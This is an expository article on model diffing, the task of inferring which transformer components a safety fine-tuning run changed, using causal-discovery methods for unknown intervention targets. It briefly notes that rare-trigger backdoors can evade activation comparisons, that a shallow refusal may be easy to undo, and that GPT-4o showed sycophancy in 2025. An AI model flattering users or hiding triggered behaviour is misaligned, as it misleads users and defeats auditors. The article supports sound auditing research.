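# Inferring which internal mechanisms a safety fine-tuning run changed

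## What it means for training to change a mechanism

Safety fine-tuning is further training that a developer gives an already trained language model to change its behaviour, for instance so that it declines to help with weapons. The developer then has two models with the same architecture, the base model from before the run and the tuned model from after it. Behavioural tests can show that the tuned model refuses more often, but not what changed inside it. Training logs don't record this either, because the developer only specifies a score to improve and an optimiser finds weights that improve it. The run may have built a new detector for dangerous requests, or it may have attached a polite refusal to a detector the base model already had, which would be a shallower change and perhaps easier to undo.

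An explanation of the tuned model alone can identify the internal features that drive an answer, but Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* that it cannot show whether those features arrived with the update or were already there. They also see a legal reason to find out, because they read the EU's AI Act and comparable American and Chinese rules as requiring providers to document what a substantial modification changed. The developer therefore has to compare the models from before and after fine-tuning, which requires some agreement on what counts as a change.

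### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes a vector of numbers for each token through a stack of layers. A layer contains attention heads, which move information between token positions, and an MLP block (for multi-layer perceptron), which transforms the vector at each position separately. Heads and blocks are examples of components. Each one adds its output to a running vector, the residual stream. Leaving out some rescaling steps, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write layer ℓ as

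h′ₗ = hₗ₋₁ + Attnₗ(hₗ₋₁)

hₗ = h′ₗ + MLPₗ(h′ₗ)

where hₗ is the residual stream after the layer. Unrolled, the equations make the stream at any depth equal to the original token vectors plus everything that every earlier component has added.

The weights are the numbers that training sets and that stay fixed afterwards. The activations are the values the network computes with those weights on a particular input. A feature is a property that the network represents, such as a request being dangerous, and researchers usually model it as a direction in the space of activations. Barez and colleagues caution that even if a direction steers a model towards or away from refusing, the model may also represent refusal elsewhere.

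Several kinds of training are common in safety work. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce example answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first trains a reward model to predict which of two answers people prefer, then trains the language model to give answers that score well on it. Preference optimisation, whose best-known form is direct preference optimisation (DPO), uses the same sort of comparisons without a separate reward model. Unlearning is meant to remove a particular body of knowledge or ability, such as knowledge useful for making a pathogen, while leaving the rest of the model unchanged.

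### The forward pass as a causal model

Causal modelling supplies a vocabulary for what such a run does. A structural causal model is a set of variables with a rule for each, and the rule computes the variable's value from its direct causes, or parents, and possibly some noise. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021) writes the rule for variable i as

Xᵢ := fᵢ(PAᵢ, Uᵢ)

with PAᵢ for the parents and Uᵢ for the noise. The function fᵢ is the variable's mechanism.

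*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) gives a simple example in which X is a digit from 0 to 9 and Y is true exactly when X is greater than 5. A hard intervention fixes Y at "true", so Y no longer depends on X. A soft intervention replaces Y's rule with another, such as "true when X is at most 5", so Y still depends on X but in a different way. In both cases Y is the intervention target, the variable whose own mechanism changed, and X's mechanism is unchanged.

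*Specialist Mediators* (Asiaee, 2026) treats one forward pass, the computation from prompt to output, as a structural causal model whose variables are the activations and whose rules are the layer computations. For example, an attention head's output is a variable, the residual stream it reads is that variable's parent, and the head's weights determine the mechanism. The causal model has no noise term because the same prompt always yields the same activations, so all the variation in a dataset of activations comes from the prompts.

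Ordinary fine-tuning changes a model's weights but not the connections between its components, so a tuned attention head reads from the same places as before but processes what it reads differently. This is a soft intervention, which *SCOUT* (2026) defines as one where a variable keeps its links to its parents while its mechanism or noise may change. Unlike in a designed experiment, nobody chooses which mechanisms a training run changes. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* calls this an "uncertain" intervention, where the learner does not know which mechanism the intervention affected.

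In the narrow causal sense, a mechanism is one variable and the function that computes it. Interpretability researchers often use the word more broadly. Barez and colleagues use it for any organisation of activations and transformations that together produce a behaviour, and Asiaee uses it only for a subgraph of the computation. Of these senses, only the narrow causal one gives a definite answer to whether training changed a mechanism.

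### Four senses of "changed"

The weakest claim is that training changed the weights. Anyone with both models can check this by subtracting one set of weights from the other, but after supervised fine-tuning the result is almost useless for identifying a particular mechanism, because most of the weights have changed. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared publicly released models before and after each stage of training and found that supervised fine-tuning left only 6 to 15 per cent of weights unchanged.

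Reinforcement learning and preference optimisation changed far fewer weights in the same comparison, leaving 68.5 to 96 per cent unchanged, but this narrows the developer's search only a little. In one 8-billion-parameter model trained with DPO, 81.4 per cent of weights were unchanged, which still leaves about one and a half billion that changed. Mukherjee and colleagues found the changes spread at similar density across nearly every weight matrix, except in the normalisation layers, which hardly changed. *Sparsity Curse* (2026), which examines reinforcement learning on tasks with automatically checkable answers, reports that most of the updates were in the middle layers instead, and that the share of altered weights grows as training continues.

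Rounding also explains part of the apparent selectivity. Models usually run on weights stored in BF16, a 16-bit format that cannot register a change smaller than roughly 1/256 of the weight's size. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, trained several models on mathematics problems and found that about 99 per cent of the weights received a non-zero gradient at each step, while about 99 per cent showed no change after rounding. The trainer keeps a more precise copy of the weights, in which the small updates can add up. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) argues that reinforcement learning does tend to change some weights more than others, and that rounding only amplifies this tendency. Both accounts can be right, and under either one, which weights show a change depends partly on the number format and the learning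 rate.

A second claim is that the activations differ. To check it, a researcher runs both models on the same prompt and compares the values at each component. But a component's activations can differ even if training didn't change that component, because its inputs may have changed. Suppose training altered a single attention head in the third layer of a 32-layer model. The head adds a different vector to the residual stream, and every later component receives a stream that contains it, so nearly every later activation shifts even though the other 31 layers are unchanged. The same thing happens in Geiger and colleagues' example if one adds a third variable, Z, that copies Y. Reversing Y's rule also reverses Z's values, although Z's rule stays the same.

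Developers usually mean the third claim: the component itself computes a different function, so it returns a different output for the same input. Such a change makes a component an intervention target, and neither of the first two claims establishes it. Separating the component's own change from the change it inherits from upstream requires additional methods. Weights can change without changing the function. In an MLP block with ReLU neurons, which pass positive values through and turn negative ones into zero, doubling every weight into a neuron, including its bias, and halving every weight out of it leaves the block's output identical on every possible input. But the neuron's own activation doubles wherever it is active, so whether a mechanism changed depends on the choice of parts. Someone who treats neurons as the variables will count a changed mechanism, while someone who treats whole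 blocks as the variables will count none.

Training can also change a function without changing any of the activations a researcher has collected. If training had moved the threshold for Y from 5 to 7, the two models would disagree only when X is 6 or 7, and a researcher whose prompts never produced those values would see no difference in Y. Similarly, a backdoor, which is a behaviour that only a rare trigger phrase sets off, would go unnoticed if no prompt contained the phrase.

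To claim that the difference also matters for behaviour, researchers have to specify which behaviour and how large a difference counts. Ciaperoni and colleagues define a behavioural shift as a change in a chosen score that exceeds a chosen threshold. They give the example of an imaginary medical assistant that is updated twice. The first update, fine-tuning on medical facts, raises the share of emergencies in which the assistant tells the user to seek urgent care from 85 to 90 per cent. With a threshold of ten points, this is not a shift, however much the weights changed. The second update only adds a prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning. The share falls to 20 per cent, which is a shift even though the weights did not change.

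Either the third or the fourth claim can be true without the other. Training may alter a component whose output no later component uses for the behaviour in question, or alter two components so that their effects cancel. A component whose function training did not change may still carry the new behaviour, because it passes along the difference from an altered component before it. Finding that refusals now run through a certain late attention head is therefore useful for understanding the tuned model, but it does not show that training changed that head.

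The available methods match these claims only roughly. According to Ciaperoni and colleagues, measures of overall similarity between two models' activations can locate where the models diverge without showing that the divergence has any effect. Comparisons of learned features describe what is different, but not necessarily what this training run caused. Swapping activations between models tests causes but does not by itself produce an explanation an auditor can read.

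### Which changes the data can pin down

Suppose the developer has settled on the third claim and has collected activations from both models on a large set of prompts. Those data can contain the answer only if it is identifiable, meaning that unlimited data of the same kind, combined with the stated assumptions, would leave only one possible value. If two different answers fit equally well, collecting more of the same data won't help.

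*Towards Causal Representation Learning* repeats a textbook example in which the number of storks in a region correlates with the human birth rate. Storks might bring babies, babies might attract storks, or economic development might drive both. All three explanations can produce exactly the same joint statistics, so more counting can't distinguish them without further assumptions, but an experiment that changed the number of storks could.

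The same problem arises when comparing two models in the chain from X to Y to Z. If a researcher records only X and Z and sees that Z has reversed, training may have reversed Y's rule, or it may have left Y alone and made Z the opposite of Y. Both explanations fit the records, so the target is not identifiable. Recording Y as well resolves the ambiguity. If Z still copies Y in the tuned model, Z's mechanism is unchanged and the target is Y. This works because the researcher knows which variables affect which, has measured every variable on the path, and has seen Y take both of its values. General results on unknown targets state similar conditions for data where the causal structure may also be uncertain.

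By this standard, supervised fine-tuning has probably altered every mechanism in a transformer at least slightly, if the mechanisms are heads and MLP blocks. Listing the whole network as changed is correct but uninformative. More low-level data would not shorten the list, because researchers already know the wiring, can inspect every intermediate value, and have both sets of weights. Geiger and colleagues remark that in one sense we already have all the low-level causal facts about such a network. To get a short list, a researcher has to ignore changes below some size, or redescribe the network in terms of features, only a few of which training might have altered. Both methods rely on assumptions that can't be justified from the weights alone.

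### Model diffing

The study of how two related models differ inside is called "model diffing", after the "diff" that programmers use to list the lines changed between two versions of a program, so that they can review those lines without rereading the rest. The hope that the changes inside a model would also fit on a short list is older than most of the methods for finding them. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) traces the problem to OpenAI's Clarity team, an interpretability group that set it out in 2018. An early public description appeared in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* (evhub, 2019), a forum post by the researcher Evan Hubinger about the thinking of the team's leader. Hubinger described model diffing as a systematic way to determine what is different between models "from the point of view of high-level concepts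 and abstractions", and suggested that an overseer could use it to follow a model's development during training.

The same post describes the team's "auditing game", in which one researcher tampers with a network, for instance so that it labels any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle, and another has to identify the change using only the altered network. Auditing a fine-tuning run is easier, at least in principle, because the auditor can compare the fine-tuned model with the original.

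By 2024, there was some evidence that fine-tuning might make only a small set of changes to a model and leave the rest mostly unchanged. Lindsey and colleagues found reason to hope so in studies where tuned models used much the same internal machinery as their base models, and in others where fine-tuning had masked an ability that was easy to bring back. More recent work starts from the same hope and a similar definition, though *Diff Mining* (2026) reports that it is often still unclear exactly what a given run has changed.

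A diff between two models can also be long. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) gives the software example of an update that changes 50 lines out of a million, and suggests that a similar tool for models might have flagged, before release, the sycophancy (excessive flattery) that appeared in OpenAI's GPT-4o in April 2025. But when researchers in Anthropic's fellows programme compared open models from different developers, a single comparison could turn up thousands of features present in only one of the two, and perhaps only a small fraction of these bore on any real risk. Models from different developers should differ more than a base model and its tuned version do, so a diff of a safety run may contain fewer features to review.

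## Finding unknown intervention targets from two datasets

In the chain from X to Y to Z, the target was easy to find because the researcher knew the links and the variables had no noise. Statisticians usually face a harder problem, in which something changed between two datasets that measure the same variables, and they may not know which variables influence which. Much of the demand for methods to find the targets comes from biology. Gene-editing tools cut the genome at sites other than the intended one, so an experimenter who meant to disable one gene may have disabled several. When researchers compare healthy and cancerous tissue, no experimenter chose the targets.

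*When Selection Meets Intervention* (2025) traces the study of what researchers can identify from such mechanism changes to Tian and Pearl (2001). *Bayesian Causal Discovery from Unknown General Interventions* (Mascaro and Castelletti, 2023) credits Eaton and Murphy (2007) with the first method for uncertain targets. Nearly all the results below assume that the researcher has measured the variables whose mechanisms changed. Learning the variables themselves from the data is a separate, harder problem.

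### One conditional distribution per variable

Draw an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, and suppose that no path of arrows leads back to its starting point. The drawing is then a directed acyclic graph. If the noise terms are independent of one another, the joint distribution splits into one factor per variable:

p(x₁, …, x_d) = ∏ⱼ p(xⱼ | paⱼ)

Here paⱼ stands for the values of variable j's parents, and p(xⱼ | paⱼ) is the distribution of variable j given those values. This factor represents variable j's mechanism in the data.

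The modularity assumption is that an intervention on a variable changes that variable's factor and no other. If S is the set of targets, the second dataset therefore has the distribution

p̃(x₁, …, x_d) = ∏ p(xⱼ | paⱼ) over j outside S × ∏ p̃(xⱼ | paⱼ) over j in S

and finding the targets means finding the factors that differ.

In a three-variable example, the first dataset has X₁ with variance 1, X₂ = X₁ + noise and X₃ = X₂ + noise. Both noise terms are independent and Gaussian with variance 1. In the second dataset, X₂ = 2·X₁ + noise and everything else stays the same. The slopes below come from regressions, which find the best straight-line prediction of one variable from another.

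| Quantity | First dataset | Second dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of X₁ | 1 | 1 |
| Variance of X₂ | 2 | 5 |
| Variance of X₃ | 3 | 6 |
| Slope of X₂ on X₁ | 1 | 2 |
| Slope of X₃ on X₂ | 1 | 1 |
| Slope of X₂ on X₃ | 2/3 | 5/6 |
| Slope of X₁ on X₂ | 1/2 | 2/5 |

The only target is X₂, whose slope on X₁ changed. The variance of X₃ doubled, so comparing only the variances would make X₃ look like a target too. But X₃ still follows X₂ with slope 1 and leftover variance 1, so its factor is the same in both datasets and its whole shift comes from the change in X₂.

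This works only if the regressions run from cause to effect. In the reverse direction, the slope of X₂ on X₃ changes from 2/3 to 5/6, although the link between them did not change. A researcher who believed the arrows ran from X₃ to X₂ to X₁ would find that all three factors had changed and report three targets.

The first dataset alone could not correct this mistake. The forward chain, the backward chain and the fork in which X₂ causes both others all imply the same single independence: once you know X₂, also knowing X₁ doesn't help you predict X₃. Graphs that imply the same independences form a Markov equivalence class, and without further assumptions, data from one setting cannot distinguish between graphs in the same class. The second dataset helps because explaining it requires changing one factor in the forward chain, two in the fork and three in the backward chain.

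Preferring the graph with the fewest changed factors relies on the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, which *Towards Causal Representation Learning* discusses. Under this hypothesis, when a system changes, usually only a few of its mechanisms change. The hypothesis is empirical and can be false. If the intervention had substantially altered all three mechanisms, all three graphs would typically need three changed factors, and counting them would not favour the true graph.

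Factors that stay the same also help identify causes. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) reviews invariant causal prediction, a method that looks for sets of predictors whose relation to a chosen variable is stable across datasets and returns the variables they all share. For X₃, the stable sets are {X₂} and {X₁, X₂}, so the method correctly returns X₂ as the cause. If the datasets had hardly differed, many more sets would have been stable, and they might have had no variable in common.

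### Finding the targets without knowing the graph

Squires, Wang and Uhler (2020) proved in *Permutation-Based Causal Structure Learning with Unknown Intervention Targets* that, with unlimited data and one extra assumption, a researcher loses nothing by not knowing the targets. They count a variable as a target if its distribution differs between the datasets no matter which other variables one conditions on, including none. In the example, X₁ does not count because its variance is the same in both datasets, and X₃ does not count because its distribution given X₂ is the same. X₂ counts because its distribution differs whether one conditions on nothing, X₁, X₃ or both.

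This definition never flags a variable whose mechanism stayed the same, because that variable's distribution given its parents does not change. It can miss a real target, but the extra assumption rules this out. Ordinary faithfulness means that every independence in the data reflects a missing connection in the graph, not two effects that happen to cancel. Squires and colleagues need a version called direct I-faithfulness, which means that a target's distribution changes whichever variables are conditioned on. They also assume that one dataset comes from the undisturbed system. Under these assumptions, the data identify the targets and narrow the possible graphs to the interventional Markov equivalence class, the same set the researcher would get by knowing the targets from the start.

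A two-variable example shows why the assumption matters. Suppose X₁ has variance 1 and causes X₂. In the first dataset X₂ = X₁ + noise of variance 1, and in the second X₂ = 0.5·X₁ + noise of variance 1.75. The variance of X₂ is 2 in both, so its own distribution is the same even though its mechanism changed. A model in which X₂ causes X₁ and X₁ is the target reproduces both datasets exactly, so a researcher could not tell the two models apart with any amount of data. A researcher who already knew that X₁ causes X₂ could identify X₂ as the target, because the slope of X₂ on X₁ has halved.

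*Causal Network Learning from Multiple Interventions of Unknown Manipulated Targets* (2016) also gives a case where the data identify the structure only if the target is known. Any such case must violate one of the assumptions made by Squires and colleagues. They point out that the parameters producing exact cancellations in linear Gaussian models have measure zero. This is less reassuring with a finite sample, where a near-cancellation looks the same as an exact one.

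Checking every conditioning set directly would mean 2^(p−1) checks for each of p variables. Squires and colleagues' algorithm, UT-IGSP (unknown-target interventional greedy sparsest permutation), avoids this by searching over orderings of the variables. For each ordering, it builds the sparsest graph that fits and scores it by adding the number of arrows to the number of variables whose factor differs between datasets. In the three-variable example, the forward chain scores 2 + 1 = 3, the fork 4 and the backward chain 5. The search reverses arrows until it can no longer lower the score. Under a somewhat stronger faithfulness assumption, it finds the right class of graphs and the right targets as the sample size grows.

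In simulations with 20 variables and up to three unintended targets per experiment, UT-IGSP recovered the graphs better than three other methods and took under a second per graph. On protein measurements from human immune cells, it did about as well without information about the targets as with it. The biologists who ran those experiments had taken care to avoid unintended effects, so this was a fairly easy test.

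### The dataset label as a variable

Joint causal inference, a framework by Mooij and colleagues, finds intervention targets through an ordinary causal graph search. The researcher stacks the two tables and adds a column C, which is 0 for rows from the first dataset and 1 for rows from the second. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* explains that an arrow from such a context variable to a measured variable means the measured variable's mechanism differs between the datasets. In the three-variable example, C is independent of X₁, and independent of X₃ given X₂, but it remains dependent on X₂ whichever other variables we condition on, so the only arrow from C goes to X₂.

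The joint causal inference framework requires that no measured variable influences the label. With several experiments there are several labels, and the framework also requires that these are all connected. *iSCAN* (Chen, Bello and colleagues, 2023) considers this unlikely in practice. With two datasets there is only one label, so the second requirement does not apply. Squires and colleagues built a version of their own algorithm on this framework. Like the original, it was correct given unlimited data, but it performed poorly in every simulation. If one statistical test missed a change, that could prevent the algorithm from reaching the right graph.

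Hidden common causes are a more serious difficulty. If the example also includes an unmeasured variable U of variance 1 that feeds into both X₂ and X₃, doubling the effect of X₁ on X₂ as before moves the slope of X₃ on X₂ from 4/3 to 7/6, although the mechanism of X₃ hasn't changed. Including X₁ in the regression doesn't help, because its coefficient moves from −1/2 to −1. The distribution of X₃ changes no matter which measured variables one conditions on, so X₃ is indistinguishable from a target by the earlier definition.

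The best available answer is then a list of candidates. *Test-Time Learning of Causal Structure from Interventional Data* (2026) reports that CITE, a method by Varici and colleagues for linear models, identifies the targets uniquely if there are no hidden common causes and otherwise returns a candidate set. CITE works from the inverse of the covariance matrix, where changes tend to stay closer to their source. In the original example, without U, the two inverse matrices differ only in the entry for X₁ and the entry linking X₁ with X₂, so the row for X₃ is unchanged.

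Jaber and colleagues (2020) treated the general case of soft interventions with unknown targets and hidden confounders, without restricting the form of the mechanisms. As *Causal Structure Learning* (2022) explains, they pair each graph with a set of interventions, and put two pairs in the same class if both imply the same independences within datasets and the same invariances between them. They call this Ψ-Markov equivalence, characterise it graphically, and supply an algorithm, Ψ-FCI, that learns the class from data. The data therefore identify a class of pairs, which may have different targets. *Learning nonparametric latent causal graphs with unknown interventions* (2023) points out that this setting allows hidden variables but requires the targets to be among the measured ones.

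Stronger assumptions can remove some of the confounding. BACKSHIFT, a method for linear systems, assumes that interventions add disturbances to some variables but leave all coefficients unchanged. Subtracting one dataset's covariance matrix from another's then cancels whatever the hidden causes contribute equally to both. *Learning Unknown Intervention Targets in Structural Causal Models from Heterogeneous Data* (2023) similarly defines a soft intervention as one that replaces the noise and keeps the function. Neither definition covers the three-variable example, where a coefficient changed from 1 to 2. Mascaro and Castelletti allow an intervention to give a variable new parents, as when a city starts to limit traffic according to last week's air quality. Ordinary fine-tuning lies between these definitions because it changes functions but not which variables are connected, so a theorem for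 noise changes does not automatically apply to it.

### Fitting the graph and the targets together

Differentiable causal discovery replaces the many separate tests with one optimisation. In the version by Brouillard, Lachapelle and colleagues (2020), in *Differentiable Causal Discovery from Interventional Data*, known as DCDI, a neural network models each variable's distribution given its parents. Each variable also has a switch for each experiment. With the switch off, the variable uses the same network as in the undisturbed data. With the switch on, it gets a separate network for that experiment. The method looks for the graph and the switch settings that maximise

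log-likelihood − λ × (number of arrows) − λ_R × (number of switches on)

In the three-variable example, leaving the switch for X₂ off would force one network to fit both a slope of 1 and a slope of 2, which would lower the likelihood. Turning on the switch for X₃ would not raise the likelihood and would add a penalty of λ_R.

Brouillard and colleagues proved that if both penalties are small enough, the settings with the highest score give exactly the right targets, along with a graph from the correct interventional equivalence class. Their theorem assumes that

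- the networks can represent the true distributions
- the interventional form of faithfulness holds
- the model's densities are positive everywhere, and the true ones have finite entropy
- there are no hidden common causes and no feedback loops
- the learner knows which dataset is the undisturbed one.

A developer comparing two models can easily meet the last condition, because the base model came first.

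The theorem applies to the exact maximum with unlimited data, but in practice the optimisation may stop at a local maximum. In tests on 10 and 20 variables with 10,000 samples and unknown targets, DCDI generally recovered the graph better than UT-IGSP, except on sparse linear systems. Brouillard and colleagues also ran DCDI with up to 100 variables and, separately, with up to a million samples. However, when Xu, Taeb and colleagues (2026) tested it on problems with 10 to 30 variables in *Mixed-Integer Programming for Causal Discovery with Unknown Hard-Intervention Targets*, it produced no usable result within their limit of one hour per setting.

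### Looking only for the differences

A researcher may not need either graph to find what changed. DCI, a 2018 method by Wang and colleagues, directly estimates the difference between two linear Gaussian systems. *Identifying General Mechanism Shifts in Linear Causal Representations* (2024) tested DCI on linear systems, which it is meant for, with 5 to 15 variables. DCI's F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged variables that are real targets) and recall (the share of real targets that are flagged), ranged from 0.60 to 0.92. DCI usually found every target but also flagged variables that had not changed.

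iSCAN, the method of Chen and colleagues, does the same job for nonlinear systems. It assumes that each variable is a function of its parents plus independent noise:

Xⱼ = fⱼ(PAⱼ) + Nⱼ

The method uses the score of the data, here meaning the gradient of the log-density, which is how quickly the log-density rises or falls as each variable changes. This score is unrelated to the scores that UT-IGSP and DCDI optimise. The method differentiates the score's j-th entry again with respect to xⱼ, which gives a curvature at each data point.

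For a single dataset, the log-density is a sum of one term per variable, and xⱼ appears in its own term and in its children's terms. With Gaussian noise of variance σ², its own term contributes a constant curvature of −1/σ². If the functions are nonlinear, the children's terms contribute a curvature that varies from point to point. A variable is therefore a leaf, meaning it has no children, exactly when its curvature is constant.

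The next step is to pool the two datasets. If a variable is a leaf in both and has the same mechanism in both, the two distributions and their mixture share its factor, so its curvature in the pooled data is still constant. If its mechanism changed, the mixture has no such common factor and the curvature varies. The main theorem of Chen and colleagues is that a shared leaf is a target if and only if its curvature in the pooled data has positive variance.

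The algorithm then has four steps:

1. Estimate the curvatures in each dataset separately, and find a variable whose curvature is constant in both. This is a shared leaf.
2. Estimate that variable's curvature in the pooled data, and mark the variable as a target if the curvature varies.
3. Delete the variable from both datasets. Because it has no children, the remaining variables still follow the same kind of model.
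4. Repeat until no variables are left.

Suppose X₂ = sin(X₁) + noise changes to X₂ = 2·sin(X₁) + noise, while X₃ = sin(X₂) + noise stays the same. At first, X₃ is the only leaf. Its pooled curvature is constant, so the algorithm marks it as unchanged and deletes it. X₂ is now a leaf, and its pooled curvature varies, so the algorithm marks it as a target. X₁ comes last and shows no change. The deletions also give a valid causal order, which a second procedure can use to look for each target's parents and check which arrows appeared or disappeared.

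iSCAN requires that the functions be nonlinear in every parent, that there be no hidden common causes, and that the log-density of the noise have constant curvature, which in effect means Gaussian noise. Without nonlinearity, it can pick the wrong targets. In the original straight-line example, all curvatures within each dataset are constant, so all three variables look like leaves at once. Applied literally, the algorithm would then mark X₂ and, wrongly, X₁. But iSCAN doesn't require faithfulness, a sparse graph, or information about which dataset came first. Its search for targets also doesn't rely on the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, though the later search for changed arrows takes much less computation if few variables changed.

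Variances estimated from real samples are never exactly zero, so Chen and colleagues divide the pooled variance by the smaller of the two single-dataset variances. They flag the variable if this ratio exceeds a threshold they set at 2. Computing time grows with the cube of the number of samples.

The iSCAN paper compares its method with DCI, UT-IGSP and four others on random nonlinear systems of 10, 20, 30 and 50 variables. Each dataset had 500 samples, a fifth of the variables had changed, and each configuration was run 30 times. iSCAN had the highest average F1 score in every configuration, including those with two kinds of non-Gaussian noise that its theorem does not cover. But the changes were large, since each altered variable lost up to three of its parents' influences, and those influences had four times the amplitude of the rest. DCI also assumes linear systems, which these were not,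 and UT-IGSP ran with its default settings.

A harder test used randomly drawn smooth functions and 1,000 samples per dataset. On the sparsest graphs, DCI sometimes had better precision and F1 scores than iSCAN, although iSCAN still found more of the real targets. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the rule they used in this test to cut off the ranked list of suspects. When they instead took as many variables from the top of the list as there were real targets, usually more than 80 per cent were correct. A good ranking may be more useful than a good cut-off to an auditor who can inspect only a few components.

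### Hard interventions and feedback loops

A 2026 paper by Xu and colleagues extends these methods to hard interventions in linear Gaussian systems, where a target stops depending on its parents. Greedy and gradient-based searches can miss the best solution, so Xu and colleagues recast the problem as a mixed-integer program, a kind of optimisation problem for which a solver can prove that no better solution exists. For each variable and each possible set of parents, the method first works out which experiments are best explained by an intervention on that variable. The solver then only has to choose one parent set per variable without creating a loop.

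This approach found a provably optimal answer on 126 of 180 fits, compared with 34 for a direct formulation of the same problem. On the denser graphs, it also wrongly flagged fewer variables as targets than UT-IGSP did. But with 20 or 30 variables, the median fit on these graphs took more than an hour.

Xu and colleagues also used 40,000 measurements from a light tunnel, a physical device with coloured lamps and sensors whose causal links are known. Without being told which lamp the experimenters had intervened on, the method recovered all 23 links, with 4 false ones. UT-IGSP had at least 7 false links, and GnIES had at least 6. GnIES assumes that interventions change only the noise, and in simulations it recovered the graph less accurately than the new method. Xu and colleagues attribute the simulation result to a mismatch between this assumption and the hard interventions in the data. A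 wrong assumption about the type of intervention can therefore make the recovered graph less accurate, even when a method treats the targets as unknown.

*SCOUT* allows feedback loops, nonlinear mechanisms and non-Gaussian noise together with soft interventions. It uses a penalised likelihood much like DCDI's and has a similar guarantee that the exact maximum gives the right targets and a graph from the right equivalence class. The theorem still assumes that there are no hidden common causes and that the system settles into a unique state for each draw of the noise. In practice, the method guarantees a unique state by using only contractive functions, which always bring two different inputs closer together.

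Its simulations had 10 variables and 10 experiments, each with one target and 1,000 samples. The score was the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect and guessing would give about 0.1. *SCOUT* scored between 0.975 and 1 at recovering the targets when the intervention shifted or rescaled a variable's noise. For noise shifts, it still scored 1.00 with 70 variables, where BACKSHIFT had fallen to 0.03 or below. But when the intervention reversed the sign of the variable's function, *SCOUT*'s score dropped to 0.26 with Gaussian noise and to about 0.6 with the two other kinds of noise.

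The explanation in *SCOUT* is that function changes altered the distribution less than noise changes did, so finite samples contained less evidence of them. Cancellation may also have contributed. If a variable's parents are distributed symmetrically around zero, reversing the sign of its function can leave its own distribution unchanged, much as in the two-variable counterexample to faithfulness. Fine-tuning also changes functions, and the network's forward pass has none of the noise that these methods assume.

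## Applying the theory to a network's forward pass

A developer comparing a base model with its tuned version knows far more than a biologist comparing two tissue samples. The developer can read the network's wiring from its code, whereas the biologist has to infer which genes influence which. The developer can also inspect both sets of weights and run the same prompt through both models to get matched pairs of activations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), which argues for treating interpretability as statistical inference, counts this full access, and the freedom to intervene anywhere in the system, as an advantage interpretability has over other sciences.

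Several assumptions behind the statistical methods nevertheless fail:

| Assumption | Does it hold for a forward pass? |
|---|---|
| No hidden common causes | Yes, if the researcher records everything each component reads |
| No feedback loops | Yes, because a layer reads only what earlier layers wrote |
| A change to one mechanism leaves the others alone | Yes, unless two components share weights |
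| The learner knows which dataset came first | Yes |
| The variables have a joint density | No |
| Faithfulness | No |
| Only a few mechanisms changed | Not after ordinary supervised fine-tuning |

Shared weights are a minor exception. Some models use the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and to score candidates for the next token, so updating it changes both mechanisms. Most of the difficulty comes from the last three rows.

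### What goes wrong without noise

If Y is an exact function of X, all the data points lie on a curve, which has zero area, so X and Y have no joint density. iSCAN can't be applied because it uses the curvature of the log-density, and the theorem behind DCDI doesn't apply because it requires densities that are positive everywhere.

Independence tests also mislead when one variable fully determines another. *Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (2023) gives the example of a chain from X to Y to Z in which X determines Y exactly. Once you know X, learning Y tells you nothing more about Z. The PC algorithm, a standard method that removes an arrow when it finds such an independence, would wrongly conclude that Y has no direct effect on Z. *Efficient Neural Causal Discovery without Acyclicity Constraints* (2021) notes more generally that a deterministic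 variable's parents can replace it in any conditional distribution, so only interventions can reveal its role.

The developer already knows the arrows, so this alone would not be a serious problem, but the tests for intervention targets fail too. Suppose the base model computes Y = X and Z = Y, and training changes the first rule to Y = 2X. Squires and colleagues count a variable as a target only if its distribution differs between the datasets whichever variables one conditions on. Y and Z are equal in both models, so conditioning on either one determines the other in the same way before and after training. The criterion therefore finds no target, even though training changed Y's mechanism. If Z were noisy, the distribution of Y given Z would have differed between the models and revealed the change.

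Every transformer contains a version of this example. An MLP block adds its output to the residual stream, so the output always equals the stream after the block minus the stream before it. This is true in both models, so a researcher who conditions on both streams will never detect a change in the block, however much training altered it.

Attempts to repair the theory have only partly worked. One attempt, D-separation, extends the usual rule for reading independences off a graph to variables that are determined by their parents. *Joint Causal Inference from Multiple Contexts* (2016), the source of the dataset-label method, used D-separation in an early draft but dropped it because it doesn't capture every independence that determinism creates. *Factored space models* (2024) gives a simple case it misses, where one variable is the average of several others and a later variable depends only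 on that average. Other methods detect and adjust for deterministic relations, but *Causal Discovery in Linear Structural Causal Models with Deterministic Relations* (2021) finds that they still recover the graph only up to an equivalence class.

The assumption that few mechanisms changed fails for a different reason. Asiaee notes that dense fine-tuning, which lets every weight move, changes every parameter. Mukherjee and colleagues found reinforcement learning runs that left most weights unchanged, but even those runs altered nearly every weight matrix. In the statistical setting, assuming few changes helped to choose between graphs and kept the list of targets short. The developer already has the graph, so they lose only the short list. The size of each component's change is still useful.

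### Own change and inherited change

The developer doesn't need any of the tests above if they can compare the two functions directly. In *Explaining the root causes of unit-level changes*, Budhathoki, Michailidis and Janzing (2022) worked out how to do this for deterministic functions. In one of their examples, a person's credit score rises over a year, either because the lender installed a new scoring model or because the person became richer.

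Suppose a component computes f in the base model and f′ in the tuned model. On a given prompt it receives the input p in the base model and p′ in the tuned model, so its output shifts by f′(p′) − f(p). Adding and subtracting f′(p) gives

f′(p′) − f(p) = [f′(p) − f(p)] + [f′(p′) − f′(p)]

The first bracket is the component's own change, measured by applying two functions to the same input. The second is the change that comes from upstream, measured by applying one function to two different inputs.

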